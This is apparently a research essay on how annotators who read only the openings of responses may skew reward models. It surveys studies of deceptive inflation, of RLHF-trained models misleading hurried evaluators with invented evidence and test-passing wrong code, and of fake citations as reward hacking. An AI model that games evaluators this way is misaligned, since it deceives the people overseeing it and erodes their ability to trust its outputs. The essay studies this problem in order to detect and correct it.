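So far, the opening-only annotator has ignored the tail, but she probably has some expectation about it based on what she has read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such expectations mathematically for any AI system whose evaluators see only part of what it did. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages from the log that the evaluator reads.

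In their model, the evaluator sees an observation O(s) of the full behavior s. She has a belief about which behaviors could have produced it and judges by their average value under that belief. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true values. If the developer assumes that she saw everything, the learned score is

G_obs(s) = average value of the behaviors she considers possible, given O(s)

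For an annotator who stops early, s is the whole response and O(s) is the opening. The learned score becomes

o(a) + E[t | a]

where the second term is the value she expects the tail to have after that opening. Training a language model on this score maximizes how good its responses look to someone who reads the opening and imagines the rest.

In the tenant's item, A's practical first step may lead annotators who read only the opening to expect accurate advice later. If they expect A's tail to be half a point better than B's, A's lead grows from 1 point to 1.5, and the share of them who choose A rises from 73% to 82%.

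Lang and colleagues prove that the learned score ranks language models correctly if the evaluator knows exactly how each one behaves and reasons ideally about it. Such an evaluator would know how often a confident opening comes before a wrong deadline, and would allow for it. They call this case unrealistic. An annotator who rarely reads past the opening has little chance to learn how good the rest is, and the language model changes with each round of training.

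### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which an output looks better than it is, and underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse. They then compare an AI's policy (its way of behaving) with a reference policy.

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy looks better than the reference on average and has a larger average overestimation error.
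- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference but is worth less.

"Deceptive" doesn't imply that the AI intends to mislead anyone.

Their theorem compares a policy that has the best learned score but is not truly the best with one that is truly the best but does not have the best learned score. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The theorem assumes that the AI's behavior fully determines what the evaluator sees, that she chooses by the formula above, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for the learned score. DPO has the same problem.

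For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals how good the policy looks minus how good it is. The policy that training favors looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore be overestimated more on average, underestimated less, or both.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate what this could mean for responses with unread tails. The first two rows are for a trusting annotator, who assumes every tail is worth 2, and the last two are for a suspicious one, who assumes every tail is worth 0.

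| Response | Opening | Tail | Assumed tail | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Impressive opening, bad ending | 3 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Careful throughout | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Long preview first | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

With the trusting annotator, training favors the impressive opening, and overestimation rises from 0 to 3, which is deceptive inflation. For example, the response might promise the tenant an exact deadline in its first sentence and give the wrong one in its last paragraph. Invented references are a similar case. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that only checking can distinguish a response that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this expensive step.

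With the suspicious annotator, training leads to overjustification. It favors the long preview, which reduces underestimation from 2 to 0.5 but also the true value from 4 to 3. The response might list everything it will cover and every law it will mention before telling the tenant what to do. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

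A summary at the top isn't overjustification if it makes the response more useful. Many users probably stop reading early too, and for them a good opening is worth more than the sum of o and t implies. But a tenant who needs to know a deadline will look for it anywhere in the response, and may miss the deadline if the response gets it wrong.

### Does training make the endings worse?

Endings don't necessarily get worse. Developers normally add a penalty during reinforcement learning that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the standard formula for the ideal result, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to

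old probability × e^(score / λ)

with λ the strength of the penalty. If the score depends only on the opening, every tail that could follow a given opening gets the same multiplier. Training makes some openings more common, but after any particular opening, each tail is exactly as likely as before.

The model's endings therefore improve if the favored openings usually come with good endings, and get worse if they usually come with bad ones. The score does not reward the model for correcting a wrong deadline. Actual training only approximates the formula, and any accidental credit for features of the endings would also change them.

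The formula also shows how training can amplify an error in the labels. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and λ is 0.5. Of the trained model's responses that are either A or B, 1.8% are A if all annotators read in full, 59% if 30% read in full and the rest judge by openings, and 88% if all judge by openings. In the last case, only 73% of the labels favored A.

### When is a correction possible?

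A developer who knew what the evaluator saw and what she believed about the rest could search for true values that would lead to her choices. Lang and colleagues show that this search finds the true values, up to an added constant, if only one set of values fits the choices apart from that constant. Otherwise, an *ambiguity* remains that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove.

When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. In four simple simulations, accounting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. It failed in the fourth because the ambiguity was too large. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful simulations, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

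When annotators don't read the end of a response, their choices can still help a developer penalize faults there if the same kind of fault sometimes appears in openings. For example, if some responses give a wrong legal deadline in the first sentence, annotators who know the law can penalize it, and a developer could apply the same penalty to wrong deadlines near the end. But a fault that occurs only at the end, such as a final paragraph that contradicts the opening, doesn't affect any annotator's choice, so any score a reward model gives it would fit the data.

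Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, then using it to score whole outputs. This suits cases where the evaluator missed something because it was out of view, not because she couldn't understand it. They present the idea as preliminary and haven't tested it. For preference annotation, the developer would also need a record of where each annotator stopped reading.

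Comparisons cause another problem because they reveal only differences between scores. Suppose a reward model adds up a value for each paragraph, and every annotator reads three paragraphs of each response. Adding 0.5 to every paragraph's value wouldn't change any predicted preference between these openings. But it would raise the score of a ten-paragraph response by 2.5 points more than that of a five-paragraph one, which is a new length bias. Lang and Forré acknowledge the general problem and leave measuring its size to experiments.

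Real annotators also stop in different places. The formula for G_obs requires that the response determines what the evaluator sees, and Lang and colleagues note that their derivation fails when what the evaluator sees is partly random. In the tenant's pair, averaging the two groups' score differences gives 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 1 = +0.10, but the fitted difference is +0.19 because training averages the groups' choices rather than their scores.

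A simpler remedy is to pay for some full readings, and Lang and colleagues suggest combining expensive full observations with cheap partial ones. If a developer could identify the 30% of labels on the tenant's pair that came from full readers, keeping only those would restore the right ranking. However, this could introduce another bias, because annotators may be more likely to finish a response they already prefer. The developer could avoid this by choosing items at random and making sure that annotators read those in full.

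### An experiment with hurried evaluators

The best-known experiment on this problem comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They approved wrong outputs much more often after the models were trained with RLHF. The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's.

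| Task | Reward in training | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Model trained on human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases in the paper's abstract, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. The relative increases are 59% and 62%. The rates cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while correctness barely improved.

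Evaluators in the reading task left most of the evidence unread. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (about 3,750 words), which take an average reader almost 16 minutes. In three minutes, that reader could get through 19% of the passage, with no time left for the model's answer and its supporting argument. Evaluators used the full three minutes before and after RLHF, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the result.

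After training, the model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the resulting models misled evaluators far less often.

This resembles deceptive inflation, since the outputs looked better without being better. But the study concerns evaluators who couldn't check the passage, or how a program would handle other inputs, so it provides little evidence about the ends of responses. Everyone also had the same time for a given task, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from time pressure.

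In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the original paper's findings. They found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so the reward models couldn't check whether an answer was correct. During training, the language model received only a short extract, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could still earn more reward by sounding persuasive.

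Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat. When they removed the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but other parts of the original setup also mattered. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with human evaluators, and there seem to be no other replications.

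The original researchers reply in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The critics respond that the paper never mentioned these choices. They accept that optimizing for human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but think the paper greatly overstates the size of the effect.

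Withholding the passage also imitates a hurried annotator poorly, because a reward model trained on her choices still receives the text she skipped and may be able to use it. In the rerun, the reward model had learned from general human preferences, yet training against it made answers more accurate once it received the story. A reward model may therefore sometimes favor correct content that few annotators checked, if what it learned from other examples carries over. The derivation for unlimited data rules this out for tails that never affect any choice, but real reward models learn from limited data and from both careful and hurried readers.

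## Do trained reward models depend mainly on openings?

A reward model trained on only the first half of each response scores about as well on a standard benchmark as one trained on the full text. The same thing happens when the labels come from AI models that received every response in full, so the result doesn't show that people stop reading halfway. In a test with planted errors, a widely used reward model was better at penalizing late errors than early ones, so reward models don't necessarily ignore endings.

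### Training on part of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the chosen and rejected responses in several preference datasets to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and kept the original preference labels. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each version, starting from gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The score is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%.

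| Training data | Full text | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The first half of each response was enough for reward models to match or nearly match their full-text performance in all four datasets, but the first quarter was not. With the first quarter of each RLHFlow response, the reward model kept only about a third of its advantage over guessing.

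These totals don't show the large changes in individual categories. On the Skywork data, cutting responses to 40% lowered the chat score from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised the reasoning score from 70.4% to 81.0%. A simple average of the four categories would be 75.2%, slightly below the 75.9% for full responses. The RLHFlow gain also came from reasoning. When Qi and colleagues removed half of every response, the reasoning score rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while chat and safety fell slightly.

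Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise. Some of the changes in scores may instead be random variation, since the paper gives only one result for each setting and some results are erratic. For example, Skywork's reasoning score was 81.0% with the first 40% of each response, 70.6% with 33% and 74.5% with 25%.

They also trained separate reward models for the four qualities that UltraFeedback rates. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40%, 80% with the first 20% and 71% with the first 10%. For truthfulness, accuracy fell only from 85% with full responses to 81% with the first 20%, which is surprising because a false statement can appear anywhere in a response.

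Cutting every response to the same percentage of its length preserves which one was longer. If one response has 600 tokens and the other 300, keeping the first 40% leaves 240 and 120 tokens, so a reward model can still learn to favor length. Cutting responses after a fixed number of tokens would remove this difference from most pairs.

A more basic limitation is that RewardBench uses full responses. A reward model trained on openings might learn what a clear explanation or a careless mistake looks like, then recognize either one near the end of a test response. The experiment therefore shows that openings contain enough information to train on, but it doesn't show that the reward model ignores the rest.

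Reward models seem able to apply what they learn from shorter texts to longer ones. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained a reward model on each. All four models did about equally well on a test of long responses.

### Why DPO changes openings most

Qi and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Skywork data, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for length. Training on full responses raised the win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of each response raised it to 25.2%, and training on the first third raised it to 23.5%. Training on the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than before DPO. The test has only 805 prompts, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

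Another experiment compared a model trained with DPO to the same model before that training. The KL divergence between their next-token probabilities, a measure of how much those probabilities differ, was highest at the start of a response and fell as the response went on.

They then had the DPO model write the first part of each response and the earlier version write the rest. At the same total divergence, these responses received a higher reward than responses from a blend of the two models.

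A reward based only on the opening would produce this pattern, as the previous section showed, but a reward that covers the whole response could also produce it if the opening largely determines the rest. For example, once a response to the tenant begins with "First, send a dated letter", either model will probably continue with practical steps.

Changing the first few words of a response can be an efficient way to improve what follows. In *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a strong model wrote the first few tokens of a response and a weaker model completed it. Even when the strong model wrote fewer than ten tokens, the full response earned a significantly higher reward than one the weaker model wrote alone.

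### Who wrote the labels?

Most of the Skywork labels did not come from human annotators, though Qi and colleagues describe them as human-annotated. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labeled each part of the original dataset.

| Labeled by | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

The version that Qi and colleagues used leaves out about 5,000 of the ArmoRM pairs because their prompts may overlap with RewardBench. The ArmoRM pairs still make up about 71% of that version. For each of their prompts, a language model wrote five responses, and the ones with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores became the chosen and rejected responses.

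Almost half of the human-labeled pairs are safety items that the developers assembled by a rule, treating a refusal as the better response to a harmful request and a helpful answer as the better response to a harmless one. A refusal is usually obvious from the first sentence, which may explain why Skywork's safety score fell only from 82.2% to 80.3% when the reward model was trained on a quarter of each response.

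The other 7,221 human-labeled pairs come from HelpSteer2, where people rated each response on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. These pairs are the closest to ordinary preference annotation, but they make up only 9% of the dataset.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to produce all the labels in *UltraFeedback*. They put four complete responses into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score each from 1 to 5 and give reasons. The responses averaged 305 tokens, or about 230 words.

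The origin of the RLHFlow labels is less clear. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated more than half of the labels in a larger RLHFlow collection of about 700,000 pairs. Qi and colleagues used an RLHFlow set of about 80,000 pairs, which may have a different share of GPT-generated labels.

Openings can therefore predict labels well even when nobody skipped the endings. An AI labeler may still give some parts of a text more weight than others. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models were best at detecting errors near the end of financial documents and worst with those in the middle. If UltraFeedback's labeler had the same tendency, its labels would not depend more on openings than on endings.

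### Reddit votes are a different kind of label

Language models write one token after another, so the start of a response shapes everything that follows. Qi and colleagues checked whether this explained their results by repeating the test on the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), which contains comments written by people. The total score barely changed when they kept only 40% or 50% of each comment, so the way models generate text can't be the whole explanation.

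However, SHP's 385,000 preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit comments in 18 forums, not from paid annotators' choices, according to Stanford's description of the dataset. Earlier comments tend to get more votes because more people see them, so a later comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one.

Voters don't have to read both comments, and they can see how others have voted. According to the description, a high score attracts more positive votes. Many voters probably skip the ends of long comments too, but the data contain no record of what they read.

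Using human-written text also doesn't show whether openings decide the votes or simply predict the quality of the rest.

### How well does the first half predict the label?

Ordinary reward models give a usable score only at the end of a response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models to estimate, at every token, the score the complete response would receive. He trained and tested them on separate parts of the version of the Skywork data that Qi and colleagues used.

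The largest model picked the chosen response 88.9% of the time from the first half of each response and 93.6% from the full text. The first-half figure could be this high because each response's quality is consistent throughout. By the earlier bell-curve formula, judgments from first halves would agree with judgments from full responses 89% of the time if the quality gap between two responses' first halves had a correlation of about 0.77 with the gap between their second halves.

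Smaller models got much less out of the first half. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 63.5% from the first half and 84.2% from the full text. Nikulkov also points out that these midway scores estimate how the response will turn out, not how good the opening is in itself.

Ordinary reward models picked the right response only 48% to 60% of the time when their scores were taken midway through each response. This doesn't show that the models ignore openings, because their training never used midway scores.

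Scoring an opening as if it were a complete response works better. Wang and colleagues gave ArmoRM only the first 100 tokens of each response, and its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with its scores for the full responses. ArmoRM also labeled most of the Skywork data, so this correlation may be one reason truncation did so little harm there.

The correlation is probably somewhat inflated. Some responses had fewer than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. Wang and colleagues also seem to have combined responses to different prompts, and some prompts may lead to high scores whatever the response.

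Two other studies show that scoring more of a response still gives a better estimate of its final score. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which used 50 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, the correlation between partial and final scores rose steadily as the scored part grew. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that partial scores fluctuated widely from sentence to sentence, and that a response with a low early score can still end with a very high one.

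### Planting errors near the end

Researchers can test a reward model's sensitivity to endings directly by damaging only the end of a response. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test, planting errors throughout long texts. They had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each response, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase in one and similar but true or harmless text in the same place in the other.

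They made one insertion for every 1,000 tokens, which gives 36 positions per prompt across the eight lengths. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, that makes 7,200 pairs, which matches their total if each pair contained a single error.

They tested a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on full responses from the data that Qi and colleagues truncated. It was more likely to rank the clean copy higher when the error was near the end, and response length made little difference. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, did worst when the error was in the middle and became less accurate as responses got longer.

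The Skywork result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models depend mainly on openings. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model concentrates on later text because the two texts in a training pair share a prompt and differ only after it, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that the score comes from the last token, which is closest to the late errors.

However, this test measures only whether an error lowers the score, not by how much. An error that lowers the score by 0.01 points counts the same as one that lowers it by 3. In the tenant's item, a reward model might lower response A's score for its wrong deadline but still rank it above B for its practical opening. Also, most of the Skywork labels come from AI, so the test doesn't show how a reward model would behave if it were trained on labels from annotators who skipped the endings.

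Reward models for mathematics give mixed evidence. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied models that estimate whether a solution is correct. Removing the last half of the steps often changed the score more than removing the first half. This may be partly because a solution without its last steps looks unfinished.

When one of these reward models had to choose the best of four solutions, the first half of each solution seemed to matter slightly more than the second. The table gives average accuracy across four sets of problems.

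| How the solution was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4% |
| Reward model scored full solutions | 66.2% |
| Reward model scored solutions without the last half of the steps | 65.0% |
| Reward model scored solutions without the first half of the steps | 64.4% |

The gap between the last two rows is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it shows that the part of a text that most affects its score isn't necessarily the part that matters most for choosing between texts.

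### Comparing human and AI labels on the same pairs

If incomplete reading affects human labels, openings should predict those labels almost as well as full texts do. If an AI judge labels the same pairs, the full text should improve prediction more. Human labels are noisier than the AI judge's, so this comparison requires some care.

Suppose a model predicts error-free labels with 80% accuracy from openings and 90% from full texts. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, its accuracy falls to 68% and 74%. The benefit of the full text shrinks from ten percentage points to six even though nobody skipped anything. A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that openings preserve:

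S = (accuracy from openings − 50%) / (accuracy from full texts − 50%)

S is 0.75 in this example, with or without the random errors, and 0.89 for Nikulkov's largest model. A higher S for human labels than for AI labels on the same pairs would suggest that people relied more on openings than the AI did.

Data suitable for this comparison already exist, but none of the studies covered here has used them for it. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes Preference-Dissection, a set of 5,240 pairs from Chatbot Arena with choices by people and 32 language models. The people were visitors to a website, so the result might not apply to paid annotators.

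### A parallel from search engines

Search engines have a related problem. Many of them use a model to turn each document and query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and then compare the two. If the answer usually comes early in the training documents, the model can do well in training even if its embeddings represent later text poorly.

*Dwell in the Beginning* (2024) finds that training led embedding models for document retrieval to represent the beginnings of documents better than the rest. Training examples can therefore affect which part of a text a model uses, as well as which features it detects there. A reward model could similarly learn to depend mainly on openings if annotators penalized errors only there.

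The comparison is limited because a search model must compress a document before receiving the query, so it has to leave something out. A reward model processes the prompt and response together and can check the response for problems relevant to that prompt.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No single study covered here recorded what annotators read, trained a reward model on their choices, and then tested how the model scored responses with flaws near the end. Researchers could do this in four steps.

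1. Prepare pairs of 500-word responses of similar quality. Make three versions of one response in each pair: one without a flaw, one with a flaw near the beginning and one with the same flaw near the end. Any reader should be able to recognize the flaw, such as a claim that a $900 deposit minus $200 for repairs leaves $800. Each annotator sees only one version.
2. Assign annotators at random to two groups and record their word coverage. One group reads as usual. The other sees the text in stages and has to answer a question about the last part.
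3. Train one reward model on each group's labels and another on an AI judge's labels for the same pairs. Start from the same language model each time, and repeat the training several times to measure random variation.
4. Insert flaws early or late in new responses and measure how far each reward model's score falls.

The main result would be the ratio of the score drop for a late flaw to the score drop for an early one. Researchers should compare this ratio between the reward models instead of expecting it to equal 1, since a reward model may react more strongly to late text for reasons unrelated to the labels. The ratio also accounts for random guessing, which shrinks all the score differences.

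Suppose a flaw takes two points off a response for any annotator who sees it, and the responses are otherwise equally good. Annotators who see the flaw choose the flawed response 11.9% of the time. If all ordinary annotators see an early flaw but only 40% reach a late one, they choose the response with the late flaw 34.8% of the time.

A reward model that treats early and late flaws separately would learn a penalty of 2 points for the early flaw and 0.63 for the late one, a late-to-early ratio of about 0.3. If it learned a single penalty for both, and early and late flaws were equally common, the penalty would be about 1.2 points and the ratio would be 1. It would then penalize late flaws more than the annotators did and early flaws less.

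| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Late flaws cost less than early ones, but only with ordinary annotators' labels | The reward model learned to overlook late flaws because annotators hadn't read that far |
| Late flaws cost less with all three sets of labels | Something other than incomplete reading is responsible |
| With ordinary annotators' labels, flaws cost less than with full readers' labels, by the same amount in both places | The reward model applied what it learned from openings to endings |
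| The two groups' labels give the same penalties | Incomplete reading had little effect on the reward model |

Paying annotators $12 an hour to label 10,000 pairs per group would cost about $18,400, assuming 4.6 minutes per pair. The actual cost would be higher because the second group has extra work.

An easier first step would be to use the reading records in PreferRead to test whether the part each annotator read predicts her choice as well as the full responses do. Researchers would have to cut both responses at the same point, because annotators tend to skip more of the response they reject, and cutting each one where the annotator stopped would reveal her choice through the lengths alone.
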